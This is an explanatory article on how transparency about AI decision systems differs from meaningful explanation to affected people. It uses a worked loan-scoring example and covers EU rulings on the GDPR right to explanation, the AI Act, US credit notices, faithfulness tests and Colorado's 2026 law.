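# Transparency of AI systems to affected people and outside reviewers, and how it differs from meaningful explanation

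## What transparency and explanation each give people

Banks, employers, public agencies and online platforms use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to decide, or help staff decide, who gets a loan, a job interview, a welfare payment or an account. These systems typically turn data about a person into a score or category, and the decision then follows from a fixed rule or an official's judgment. People who want accountability for these decisions usually ask for transparency, explanation or both. Transparency means making information about a system or its actions available, ideally in a form that others can check. A meaningful explanation is an account of one decision that the affected person can understand and use to challenge it.

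Policy documents often do not separate transparency from explanation. The guidelines of the European Commission's expert group on AI, as summarized in *Two Means to an End Goal* (Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues, 2025), treat explainability as one component of transparency, along with keeping records and making sure that users know when they are dealing with a machine. The two do overlap, because an explanation is also information that somebody makes available. But a company can publish a great deal about a system without giving any individual a reason for a decision. Even when it does give a reason, people outside the company may have no way to check it.

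An affected person is someone about whom an AI system makes or influences a decision, whether or not they use the system. An outside reviewer is an auditor, regulator, researcher, journalist or court that examines a system but isn't part of the organization that built or runs it. Both ask for information held by the developer, which builds the system, and the deployer, which uses it to make decisions about people. The developer and deployer may be the same company. When they are separate, the deployer may know little about the system. *Reclaiming transparency* (Busuioc, Curtin and Almada, 2022) cites a finding by the Netherlands Court of Auditors that ministries which had outsourced their algorithms had only limited knowledge of them and referred questions about quality to the supplier.

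Affected people and outside reviewers also need different things. *What goes into an explanation?*, guidance from the United Kingdom's data protection regulator, the ICO, lists the possible audiences as staff who work with a system, people affected by its decisions, and auditors or external reviewers. Each may need a different level of detail. *Habemus a Right to an Explanation* (Nannini, 2024) describes a similar, "layered" reading of European data protection law, in which individuals receive meaningful information about automated decisions, while regulators and expert third parties get deeper access to oversee the system as a whole.

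### A refused loan

Suppose that a lender scores applicants with the following formula and lends to anyone who has at least 350 points:

points = 300 + 4 × income in thousands of euros − 3 × debt ratio in percent − 40 × missed payments

A feature is an item of information about a person that a model uses, so this model has three. An applicant has an income of €40,000, a debt ratio of 30 percent and one missed payment on file. She gets 300 + 160 − 90 − 40 = 330 points, and the lender refuses her. But the missed payment is not hers. With a correct file, she would have 370 points and get the loan.

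If the lender tells her only that an AI system took part in the decision, she learns that there is a score and can ask for it, but she still doesn't know why she fell short.

Documents about the whole system help the applicant more when they are more detailed. She can only guess from a description that names the three features. With the formula, she can work out that her own figures come to 370 and conclude that the lender must be using different ones, but she can't tell which figure is wrong. An outside reviewer learns far more from the same documents. Given the formula and a set of past applications, a reviewer can calculate whether the 40-point penalty falls mostly on one group of people, or whether missed payments predict default at all.

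A record of the single decision would list the inputs (income 40, debt ratio 30, missed payments 1) and the output (a score of 330). The applicant can see at once that the number of missed payments should be 0. An outside reviewer who read the same record would find nothing wrong, since 330 is the correct result for those inputs, and would have to check the source of the data to discover the error. The deployer may keep such a record to itself or issue a signed copy, called a receipt, to another party.

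In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court issued an early ruling on a score whose data the defendant could see but whose formula he could not. The sentencing judge had considered Loomis's score from COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending, whose developer kept the weighting of factors as a trade secret. The court allowed this within limits, reasoning in part that Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers listed in his report. It required future reports to warn judges that the weighting was secret.

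The applicant might instead ask the lender for an explanation, which is likely to take one of two forms. One is a feature attribution, which shows how much each feature raised or lowered the output. With a formula this simple, anyone can see that her income adds 160 points, her debt ratio takes away 90 and the missed payment takes away 40. The full list would lead her to the error. A letter that gave only the largest item against her would mention the debt ratio, and she would pay down her debts instead.

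A counterfactual explanation states a small change in the person's data that would have changed the decision. For example, "You needed €5,000 more income" is true because €5,000 would have added 20 points and brought her to 350. She would also have got the loan with a debt ratio seven percentage points lower, or with no missed payment. Only the statement about the missed payment would prompt her to check her file. Pamuk (2025), in *Beyond Transparency*, an article on government use of algorithms, notes that useful counterfactuals pick small changes to things the person can control. Nobody can undo a past missed payment, so a lender that followed this sensible advice would tend to leave out the one statement that exposes the mistake.

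A justification defends a decision, or the rule behind it, by appeal to a moral, political or legal standard, whereas a causal explanation describes how the result came about. In this lender's formula, one missed payment counts against an applicant as much as €10,000 of income counts for them. The lender might defend that weighting with repayment statistics, and a consumer group might reply that it is too harsh on people who missed a single payment. They could debate the weighting without noticing that the applicant's file is wrong.

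### Contesting and recourse

The ICO guidance gives contesting a decision and seeking recourse as purposes of explaining the reasons for it. Someone who thinks the reasoning is flawed can use the explanation to contest the decision, arguing that it is wrong and that the deployer should reverse it. Someone who accepts the decision as right can seek recourse, using the explanation to work out what to change in their own circumstances so that a later decision comes out differently.

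An applicant who really did miss a payment may want only recourse, and the €5,000 figure is then the right thing to tell her. It serves the applicant with the false entry poorly. She may spend a year getting a raise, reapply and pass with exactly 350 points, but the false entry stays on file and keeps lowering her score with this lender by 40 points, and the lender never finds out that its data are unreliable. If she contests the refusal and wins, she gets the loan on her present income and the lender corrects the file.

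To win, she has to know about the error and also reach somebody with the authority to change the result. The ICO recognizes a separate type of explanation for this, the "responsibility explanation", which covers whom to contact for a human review, how long the review will take and what the reviewer will consider. Its "data explanation" covers which data went into a particular decision, and the ICO points out that this lets a person challenge an outcome based on incorrect or irrelevant inputs.

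A bare list of inputs gives the applicant what she needs to win her dispute, because the dispute is about a fact. According to *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (2025), however, scholars distinguish descriptive explanations, such as this list, from justificatory ones, and hold that only the justificatory kind fully supports contesting a decision, because it addresses why the decision was made. This seems right for disputes about the rule. A person who thinks that 40 points is too much for one missed payment can't make a case until the lender explains why it chose that number.

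What the lender owes her depends partly on why she should be able to contest the decision. In *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, a paper on AI that assists judges, Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025) find two kinds of answer in legal philosophy. The instrumental answer is that people who challenge decisions catch errors. The other is that a fair hearing respects a person's dignity, whether or not it changes the outcome. If a lender could remove every false entry by itself, it would owe applicants much less on the first view but would still owe them a hearing on the second.

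### Which of the two people need

Legal scholars, among them Kaminski and Urban (2021) in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue that people need an explanation to contest a decision. Kaminski and Urban observe that American proposals for regulating AI concentrate on governing systems as a whole, and they argue for adding an individual right to contest decisions, modeled on due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. Lawmakers can write precise rules for this right, with deadlines for the complaint and the reply, or set a broad standard and leave the details open. They can also limit the right to procedure or include substantive rights. Whatever form it takes, Kaminski and Urban hold that contesting without an explanation is a "meaningless endeavor" (quoted in Metikoš and van Domselaar).

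The strength of this claim depends on what counts as an explanation. If the word covers the data used, as it does for the ICO, the loan example supports the claim, because our applicant could do nothing with a bare notice. If it means only reasons, the claim goes too far. In *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions*, Dignum, Michael and colleagues object on different grounds that contesting a decision takes more than an explanation, because someone also has to assess the decision. The two positions are compatible, since an explanation can be necessary without being enough.

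Schmude and colleagues interviewed 14 specialists in AI regulation and design, who held a similar view. The researchers asked them to sort 40 cards naming ways to explain or contest a decision, and then to reason about a French welfare agency's fraud-detection algorithm from the standpoint of the agency and of a person it had flagged. Participants thought that explaining and contesting each depend on the other to be effective, and that neither helps much when the policy behind a system conflicts with the values of trustworthy AI. The participants were recruited partly through the researchers' own networks, and so small a sample can show how specialists think about the matter but not what works for claimants.

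Busuioc and colleagues are much more suspicious of explanation. In their account, transparency originally meant that the public, or someone acting for it, could see the documents, which they call the logic of disclosure. They argue that talk of explainable AI has replaced this with a logic of communication, in which the organization under scrutiny describes itself in its own words and keeps the underlying material closed. They see a precedent in the European Central Bank, which answered demands for openness by arguing that transparency meant structuring information so that the public could understand it, and so kept control over what it released.

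Their main worry is that nobody outside checks whether the explanation is true. Developers often explain a complex model with a second, simpler model that approximates it. The explanation's faithfulness, meaning how accurately it reflects what the original model did with a given input, is never perfect, and the simpler model may even rely on different features. Different techniques applied to the same decision can single out different factors, so the provider can choose the most convenient explanation. The loan example has the same problem even though its formula fits on one line, because the lender can choose among three true counterfactuals, two of which protect it from a complaint.

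Disclosing source code and training data can help people who cannot read either. Busuioc and colleagues grant that most citizens will not understand a model by looking at it, but journalists, academics and campaign groups can, and they act as "fire alarms" that alert parliaments, courts and regulators on behalf of the people harmed. Some critics also object that applicants will game a formula once they know it. Busuioc and colleagues respond with an argument from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who holds that attempts to game a well-designed system serve its purpose. For example, an applicant who pays off debts to raise her credit score also becomes a better risk.

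Busuioc, Curtin and Almada call disclosure an indispensable first step, after which some forum has to question the organization and impose consequences. They criticized a draft of the European Union's AI Act for giving affected people no right to information. The law adopted in 2024 does contain a right to explanation, but their point about unchecked accounts still holds, because a right to receive an explanation does not by itself give anyone the means to verify it.

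Pamuk, a political theorist at Oxford, accepts neither counterfactuals nor disclosure as they stand, judging each by its effect on the balance of power. A counterfactual gives a person more power to get what she wants, but she has to take it on authority, without knowing the reasons behind it or how reliable the system is. Whoever selects it gains power over her. Pamuk imagines a child protection agency whose algorithm lists what parents must do to get a child back, from keeping appointments to moving house. The parents could hardly refuse, and they would have no way to question whether the changes made sense. Disclosure produces technical material that laypeople cannot interpret, so they depend on experts, who often work for the companies that built the systems. On this view, the "fire alarms" on whom Busuioc and colleagues rely are another group the public has to trust.

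Pamuk argues that citizens need a system-level justification. Officials should publicly defend what they set the system up to achieve, how they trained it, how well it works, and who gains and loses from it, using standards that citizens settle through politics. Her best example is the algorithm that assigned grades to British school leavers when the pandemic canceled their exams. Almost 40 percent of students received lower grades than they had expected, and good students at large state schools were hit hardest. The government explained that it had wanted to limit grade inflation and keep results in line with past averages. People could then trace the harm to particular choices, and after public protests the head of the exams regulator and the education department's most senior civil servant resigned. Pamuk says the algorithm broke no law, so it would have passed a purely legal review. It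 is harder to say how much the official justifications contributed to the protests and resignations, since the lowered grades alone gave students reason to protest.

Pamuk contrasts this case with a tool that scores the risk of child maltreatment in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The county published much of its data and methods and commissioned outside evaluations, but researchers still disagree about whether the tool treats Black families and poor families fairly. Pamuk objects that county officials never defended their choices in a forum that the families could reach.

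The loan example shows a limit of the proposal. A public defense of the 40-point penalty might lead to a better rule for every later applicant, but this applicant would stay at 330 points until somebody looked at her file. Pamuk focuses on what citizens can do together about a system, while Kaminski and Urban focus on what one person can do about a decision. Pamuk also concedes that justification guarantees nothing without an engaged public and effective ways to sanction officials. Voters have much less influence over a private lender than over a county or an education ministry.

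## The Austrian credit score case and the European right to an explanation

People in the European Union can use the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, to ask a private company to explain their credit score. Article 15(1)(h) lets them ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision about them. For years, lawyers disagreed about how much a company had to reveal. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts, addressed the question on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case that began with a dispute over a phone contract. The ruling sets out what the company must provide but leaves open how anyone can tell whether its explanation is true.

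### A phone contract at €10 a month

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused to sign or extend a €10-a-month contract with a customer called CK in the court papers. The operator relied on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit agency, that she was not creditworthy enough.

CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The agency challenged the order in the Federal Administrative Court, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more. It had already sent her a score and stated that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 the court found that CK could not understand from this how the agency had arrived at the score. It concluded that the agency had broken the GDPR, or at least had not given adequate reasons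 for withholding the information.

That judgment became final, but the agency sent CK nothing more. The City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, refused to act, saying the agency had already done enough. CK then took the city to Vienna's Administrative Court, which had to work out exactly what the agency should hand over.

The Vienna court saw clear signs that the agency's account was false. The information CK had received, including the score, indicated very good credit standing. Yet the actual assessment, which led to her being refused the contract, had classed her as unable to pay even €10 a month, so the explanation seemed to describe a different result. The court reasoned that if the law gave people no way to verify such information, any company could supply incorrect information and the right to an explanation would be worthless.

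The court appointed an expert, who listed the minimum that CK needed: the personal data behind each factor (such as date of birth, address and sex), the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data earned the same value. To let her check this, the expert also wanted the agency to list scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. Advocate General Richard de la Tour, advising the CJEU in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2024), describes this as a demand for at least 25 comparable cases with the names left in.

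The loan example from the previous section shows why other people's scores matter. The applicant there received 330 points. Suppose that the lender had given her this false formula:

points = 300 + 3 × income in thousands of euros − 1 × debt ratio in percent − 60 × missed payments

The lender's figures for her give 300 + 120 − 30 − 60, which is also 330, so she can't tell from her own case that the lender invented the weights. A second applicant with an income of €50,000, a debt ratio of 20 percent and no missed payments would get 440 points under the real formula and 430 under the false one, so his actual score would show that the stated weights are false. A formula like this has four unknowns, the starting value and three weights, and four sufficiently different cases are enough to work them out. A commercial score with more factors, and with intervals for each, requires more cases.

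In February 2022 the Vienna court referred many questions to the CJEU. It asked what makes information "meaningful", and whether CK had to receive enough information to check its accuracy. It also asked what should happen when that check would expose trade secrets or other people's data.

### What the company has to explain

The CJEU began with the wording of Article 15(1)(h), which differs between languages. The information must be "useful" in the Dutch and Portuguese versions, "relevant" in the Romanian, and "significant" in the Spanish and Polish. The English "meaningful" can refer both to how intelligible the information is and to its value. The judges treated these meanings as complementary. For "logic", they drew on the Czech and Polish texts, whose terms translate as "procedure" and "principles".

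Article 22(3) of the GDPR allows people to obtain human intervention in certain automated decisions, express their point of view and contest the result. According to the CJEU, people can't make full use of these rights unless they understand the reasons for a decision, and the main purpose of the information required by Article 15(1)(h) is to help them do that. Kaminski and Urban also connect explaining a decision with contesting it. The CJEU concluded that Article 15(1)(h) gives the person "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the decision-making mechanism and its result.

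The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using the person's data to reach the result. The word "actually" matters for CK because it rules out both a general description of credit scoring and an account of a calculation that the agency had not used for the operator. The explanation must let her understand which of her data went into the decision and, according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (CJEU, 2025), how the company used them.

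A company must explain its system even if the system is complicated. It cannot meet this duty just by sending a complex formula or a detailed description of every computing step, since neither is concise and intelligible enough. This contradicts part of the expert's advice, which treated the formula as central. The objection is only to sending the formula alone. Richard de la Tour would allow a company to volunteer its algorithm if it also helped the person understand the process. If the formula were as short as the one in the loan example, the applicant would be better off having it.

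The CJEU suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell CK how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, and a later section examines whether such explanations help people challenge decisions. Its usefulness to CK would depend largely on which variation the agency chose. If the agency told her that she would have passed at another address, she could do little about it, but she would learn that her address had counted against her.

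### How CK could check the agency's account

Richard de la Tour had wanted the right to include verification, with information complete enough for CK to check its accuracy and to confirm "an objectively verifiable consistency and causal link" between the method and the result. But he thought the agency did not have to disclose its algorithm, because a person without technical training could not understand it. He proposed that the agency instead describe its method, its criteria and their weighting, and thought anonymized examples of similar cases could help.

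CK could probably verify little with that. A rough weighting would let her notice a gross contradiction, such as an excellent score followed by a refusal, but not a false account that fitted her own result, like the invented formula above. Richard de la Tour acknowledged that the information might not be enough for a check and that supplying more might harm the rights of others. He would then send the matter to a court or supervisory authority.

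The CJEU did not adopt his verification requirement. The Vienna court had asked whether the information must allow the person to determine its accuracy, but the CJEU required only an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles. It addressed CK's doubts separately. If she wanted to know whether the agency held correct data about her, she could use her right of access to those data. The applicant whose file wrongly showed a missed payment would find the error this way, without an explanation of the logic. If the agency had withheld the profile it prepared for the operator, CK could demand that too. If that profile differed from the favorable score she had received, the agency had to explain how it had reached the actual result.

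These rights would give CK much more than she had, but the new account would still come from the agency whose first account the Vienna court disbelieved. She had noticed the contradiction only because the agency had told her that her credit was good. A more careful company could give a false explanation that matched the refusal, and she could not detect this from her own file.

Checking the logic therefore requires someone outside the company who can see the formula and other people's scores. Under the CJEU's ruling, a company that believes the information it owes contains trade secrets or other people's protected data must give that information to the competent supervisory authority or court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU took this procedure from an earlier case about evidence, in which it had allowed a national court to inspect personal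 data before deciding whether to release all or part of it to the other side.

The judges also rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied people access to information when disclosure would compromise a trade secret. A member state cannot decide the balance between access and secrecy in advance for every case, and secrecy cannot justify refusing all information. The Wisconsin court in *Loomis* had let the developer keep its weighting secret, whereas the European ruling requires a company that claims secrecy to show the material to an outside body.

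An authority that held CK's data, the formula and the 25 comparison cases could recalculate every score and check whether the agency's explanation was true. The Vienna court had asked whether the authority or court should independently verify the accuracy of the company's information, but the CJEU required it only to decide how far CK's access extends. Data protection authorities can still investigate on their own initiative, since Article 58 of the GDPR entitles them to all the information they need for their work.

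The procedure also begins with the company's claim that something is secret. A company that sends a plausible but false explanation and claims no secrets does not have to submit its formula to anyone. The affected person would have to complain and persuade an authority to look. The Vienna court had also recognized that when only the authority sees the details, the person loses information she might need to contest the decision and has to trust someone else's finding that the explanation is accurate.

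The CJEU only interprets the law in such cases, so the Vienna court had to decide what the agency must disclose to CK.

### From the dispute over the GDPR to the SCHUFA ruling

Before these rulings, scholars had argued over whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation. Article 22(3) lists human intervention, the chance to express a view and the chance to contest the decision, but not an explanation. The word appears in recital 71, part of the preamble, which helps courts interpret the law but does not by itself create duties. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued in a 2017 article, which Richard de la Tour cites, that the right did not exist. Selbst and Powles replied the same year that people could derive it from the provisions on meaningful information. The CJEU in effect sided with Selbst and Powles, reading the right into Article 15(1)(h) and using the recital as support.

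CK's claim also depended on treating the agency's score as a decision. The CJEU had ruled on this question on 7 December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that an agency makes an automated decision when it calculates the probability that someone will meet payment commitments, if a third party "draws strongly" on that value in deciding whether to start, continue or end a contract. The duty to explain therefore falls on the agency, which knows how it produced the score. Otherwise, the agency could say that it only calculates a number and that its customer decides, while the customer might be unable to explain a number it bought.

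The SCHUFA ruling also brought such scores under Article 22(1), which generally bans decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on people. The ban does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorizes it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented.

Austria's data protection authority quickly informed the trade association for financial service providers about the ruling in CK's case, in a letter of 11 March 2025 (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025). According to PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions*, a court then applied the ruling to a credit agency that had denied making automated decisions. The court found that the agency did make them, because third parties relied substantially on its scores, and that it had violated Article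 15(1)(h).

Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), has since limited who can use the right. On 11 June 2026 it repeated its position of December 2025 that Article 15(1)(h) applies only where an automated decision has actually had legal or similarly significant effects on the person, not where harm is merely possible. The court faulted the lower court for making no findings about any specific decision or its consequences. On this reading, someone with a poor score who plans to apply for a mortgage can't demand an explanation of the logic until somebody has acted on the score.

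In a ruling of the same date, the court held that the macroeconomic parameters an agency feeds into its scoring algorithm are not, on their own, personal data, according to PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules*. It overturned a November 2025 finding that the agency had violated the right of access by withholding them. People therefore cannot demand these parameters merely as part of their own data. The parameters may still matter to an explanation of the logic behind a score, which the CJEU described as covering the use of "personal data and other data".

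### Newer rights in credit and AI law

Two newer EU laws contain rights to an explanation of their own. The table sets them beside the GDPR.

| Law | What triggers the right | Who owes the explanation | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | A decision based solely on automated processing, with legal or similarly significant effects | The organization responsible for the processing, which can be a credit agency | The procedure and principles actually applied |
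| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8)(a) | A creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data | The lender | The assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A decision based on the output of a listed high-risk AI system, with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights | The deployer | The role of the AI system in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |

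The rules in the Consumer Credit Directive have applied since 20 November 2026, through national laws. The assessment need only "involve" automated processing, so a lender can't avoid the duty by having an employee make the final decision. The applicant in the loan example could ask the lender for an explanation without first proving that the refusal was fully automated. CK probably could not have used this right, because an ordinary phone contract is not a loan.

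The directive also gives borrowers a standard for judging the explanation. Lenders must assess creditworthiness using relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial circumstances. If a lender's explanation relied on an applicant's age and address, the applicant could object that the lender had used the wrong kind of data.

Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, argues that technical explanations of credit scores can formally comply with such rules without helping consumers understand the result. He wants the right to an explanation to include a legal justification for the result as well as an account of how the model produced it. CK's problem was that she could not trust the account she had received. A legal justification would do little to solve this, because a company can attach a sound justification to a calculation it never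 made.

The European Parliament added Article 86 to the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, in 2023. The Act's list of high-risk systems includes tools for screening job applicants, grading students, assessing public benefit claims and scoring credit. In *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion for an Austrian ministry, Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) call Article 86 the only true right of affected persons in the Act. They read it as somewhat broader than Article 22 of the GDPR, covering any use of a high-risk system that is likely to influence the outcome substantially, even if a human makes the decision. They concede that the SCHUFA ruling removed much of the need for it.

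Lawyers may disagree about whether Article 86 covers loans. It applies "only to the extent that" other EU law does not already provide a right to an explanation. Górski concludes that the Consumer Credit Directive displaces it for credit scoring, but Wendehorst and Dorffner include credit scoring among the uses of AI that Article 86 covers. The words "to the extent" also allow a middle position, in which a borrower could invoke Article 86 for anything the directive leaves out, such as the part an AI system played alongside a loan officer.

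Article 86 also places the duty to explain on the deployer. A bank that buys scores from an agency may have to explain the role of a system without knowing how it works, so borrowers may still need the GDPR to get an explanation from the agency.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

In July 2026 the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed many of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. For the kinds of system that Article 86 covers, Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III apply from 2 December 2027. The amendments do not change Article 86 itself, which is in Chapter IX, so it should have applied since the Act's general start date, 2 August 2026.

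The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act may give people very little before December 2027. The rules that classify systems as high-risk are in the postponed part of the Act, so a deployer could argue that no system yet counts as high-risk under Article 86. The amended Article 111(2) strengthens that argument. For high-risk systems that were on the market or in use before the postponed rules apply, the Act binds developers and deployers only if the design changes significantly from that date on. Read literally, this exempts every scoring system now in use, and a company that didn't significantly change its system's design could keep the exemption after 2027. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

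The amendments also postpone the Act's logging duties and the duty to tell people that a high-risk system helped make a decision about them. Wendehorst and Dorffner point out that this notice is often how people will learn that AI was involved. Until companies have to send the notice, a refused applicant may have no reason to ask for an explanation under Article 86.

Article 22 of the GDPR has not changed. The European Commission proposed new wording for it in November 2025, as part of proposals covering both AI and data law, but lawmakers have so far adopted only the part on AI. In its guide for businesses, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, usd expects agreement on the rest in the first half of 2027.

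## Reasons for refusals in United States law: credit notices and Colorado's 2026 act

Lenders in the United States have had to explain refusals to applicants since 1976, when Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a federal law against discrimination in lending. The lender must send an adverse action notice stating the "principal reasons" for its decision. This duty covers only credit, but from 1 January 2027 a Colorado law will also require companies to explain AI-assisted refusals in other fields, including jobs, housing and insurance.

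### The credit notice

In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) use the notice as a case study and say it has two purposes. Lawmakers expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain their decisions. The notice is also meant to show applicants where they fell short, so that they can improve their application or correct an error.

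Regulation B, which implements the act, requires lenders to send a notice when they refuse credit or make some unfavorable changes to existing credit. Under its official interpretation, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender can't omit a factor that was a principal reason. But the lender doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can cite the applicant's income without saying how much would have been enough. The European right to an explanation goes further because it covers the procedure and principles that the company applied.

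Lenders have long used scorecards and other simple formulas, and some now use machine learning models that are much harder to interpret. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, issued a circular confirming that lenders must give applicants accurate reasons for refusing credit, even when a complex algorithm makes the decision. The bureau withdrew the circular in 2025, along with other guidance.

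In April 2026 the bureau also removed the "effects test" from Regulation B, under which a neutral-looking practice could count as discrimination if it disproportionately affected a protected group. The new rule kept the notice requirements and the ban on treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. Shanklin and colleagues note that neither change affected the statute or the official interpretation of the notice. A lender with a complex model must therefore still give accurate reasons, although the circular no longer states this explicitly.

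### How the comparison decides the reason

A lender can use feature attribution to pick the reasons for a notice, by calculating how much each feature lowered the applicant's score and reporting the features that lowered it most. This calculation needs a reference, which is another applicant or an average to compare the applicant with. Under the official interpretation, a lender may pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of all applicants, or below the average of those at or slightly above the passing score. It may also use another method.

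The refused loan from the first section shows how much depends on this choice. The applicant has an income of €40,000, a debt ratio of 30 percent and one missed payment, which is not hers. The lender's formula adds 4 points per thousand euros of income and subtracts 3 points per percentage point of debt ratio and 40 per missed payment. The lender finds each feature's share by multiplying the applicant's difference from the reference by the feature's points per unit. For example, she earns €5,000 less than the average applicant, which lowers her score by 20 points.

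| Reference | Income | Debt ratio | Missed payment | First reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero for every feature | +160 | −90 | −40 | Debt ratio |
| Average applicant: €45,000, 25 percent, no missed payments | −20 | −15 | −40 | Missed payment |
| Average approved applicant: €55,000, 20 percent, no missed payments | −60 | −30 | −40 | Income |

All three rows use her same file and the same formula, and in each the shares correctly add up to the difference between her 330 points and the reference score of 300, 405 or 460. But each row puts a different feature first. A notice that gives only one reason would lead her to the false entry only if it compared her with the average applicant. A notice that gives two reasons would mention the missed payment in all three cases.

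The average approved applicant is neither of the regulation's two examples, since most approved people score well above the pass mark. But comparing her with a group that barely passed could produce a notice that is even less useful to her. Suppose this group averages an income of €45,000, a debt ratio of 30 percent and one missed payment, which comes to exactly 350 points. Her missed payment then accounts for none of her 20-point shortfall, because the group also averages one. Income accounts for all of it, so the notice would list only income, even though removing the false entry would get her the loan.

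She could not learn any of this from the notice. The lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against her, so it can also leave out the reference.

### Tests that disagree about faithfulness

Someone with access to the model could test whether a stated reason is faithful to it. Shanklin and colleagues examine three such tests, which researchers developed for different kinds of explanation:

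- Infidelity applies to a full list of shares. The tester changes the inputs in many ways, predicts each change in the score from the shares, and averages the squared errors. A lower result is better.
- Sufficiency applies to a short list of features, such as the reasons in a notice. The tester keeps only those features and measures how far support for the decision falls. A smaller fall is better.
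- Comprehensiveness also applies to a short list, but the tester removes the listed features and keeps the rest. A larger fall is better, since it means that the decision depended on them.

The paper proves that any two of these tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order. An example shows how this can happen with the last two. Suppose a lender deducts 40 points if an applicant has a missed payment, an overdrawn account or both, and another 30 points for a high debt ratio. An applicant with all three problems loses 70 points. One explanation names her missed payment and another names her debt ratio.

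If the tester removes the missed payment, she still loses 70 points because of the overdrawn account. Removing the high debt ratio cuts the loss to 40, so the explanation that names the debt ratio scores higher on comprehensiveness. If the tester keeps only the missed payment, 40 of the 70 penalty points remain, compared with 30 if the tester keeps only the debt ratio, so the explanation that names the missed payment scores higher on sufficiency.

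An auditor who reports that a lender's explanations are faithful has therefore chosen a test, and a different test could have changed the verdict. Shanklin and colleagues argue that requiring faithfulness does not settle what an explanation claims, and they do not conclude that one test is right. "Missed payment" could mean that the refusal depended on the missed payment, or that the missed payment was enough to support the refusal. Auditors should choose the test that fits the explanation's purpose and give their reasons.

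Their case study applies this to a procedure for writing notices proposed by researchers at the bank Wells Fargo. The bank later filed a patent application for it. The procedure first groups related features into factors that a letter can name, such as credit history. It then takes an approved reference profile and switches the factors one by one to the applicant's values, recording how the score changes each time. It repeats this for every order of the factors and averages each factor's effect. The factors with the largest averages become the principal reasons.

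Shanklin and colleagues support using an approved profile, because the notice should explain why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving her. They favor a profile close to the pass mark, which shows her what she needed to qualify. The bank's researchers allow for this, but their illustration uses a favorable profile, set at the 75th percentile for every predictor, which would tend to produce reasons like those in the last row of the table. Closeness to the pass mark may not be enough either, because members of the group that barely passed in the loan example can share the applicant's supposed defect.

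It is harder to decide how the procedure should treat factors that act together. In the paper's example, a short credit history and high use of available credit add 4 units to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The bank's procedure splits the 4 units equally, giving each factor 2, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would remove all 4 units. If the lender had the wrong figure for the applicant's credit use, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

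Ranking factors by what happens when each one alone is corrected would solve this case but fail in others. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting one changes nothing, so neither would appear in the notice. The paper offers no rule to replace the bank's. Its example is invented, so it does not show how often real notices leave out the factor an applicant most needs to check.

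### Colorado's two laws

In 2024 Colorado passed a broad law against discrimination by "high-risk" AI systems, Senate Bill 24-205. It required risk-management programs, impact assessments, detailed disclosures to consumers and reasonable care, according to the law firm Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act, publishes draft rules*. The programs and assessments concerned systems as a whole. The law never took effect. Legislators introduced a replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on 1 May 2026 and passed it on 12 May, and the governor signed it on 14 May.

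The new act focuses on what happens to the individual. It covers technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision about someone's education, employment, housing, finances, insurance, health care, or essential government services and benefits. The 2024 law also listed legal services (Colorado General Assembly, 2024).

According to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), a deployer must give notice where people interact with the system. Within 30 days of an adverse outcome, it must send the person a plain-language description of the system's role. People can request the personal data used about them, have factual errors corrected, and ask for "meaningful human review". For at least three years, developers and deployers must keep records that demonstrate their compliance.

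The description of the system's role could contain very little detail. The lender in our example might write only that software had scored the application and that the score fell below the pass mark, which would not tell the applicant about the missed payment. She would have to use her other rights to learn more. The bill as introduced, the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision-Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026), let people ask for the system's name, version and developer, and for the types, categories and sources of the personal data. If she learned that the lender used payment records from a particular credit agency, she would have somewhere to look, but she would still need the data themselves to find the false entry.

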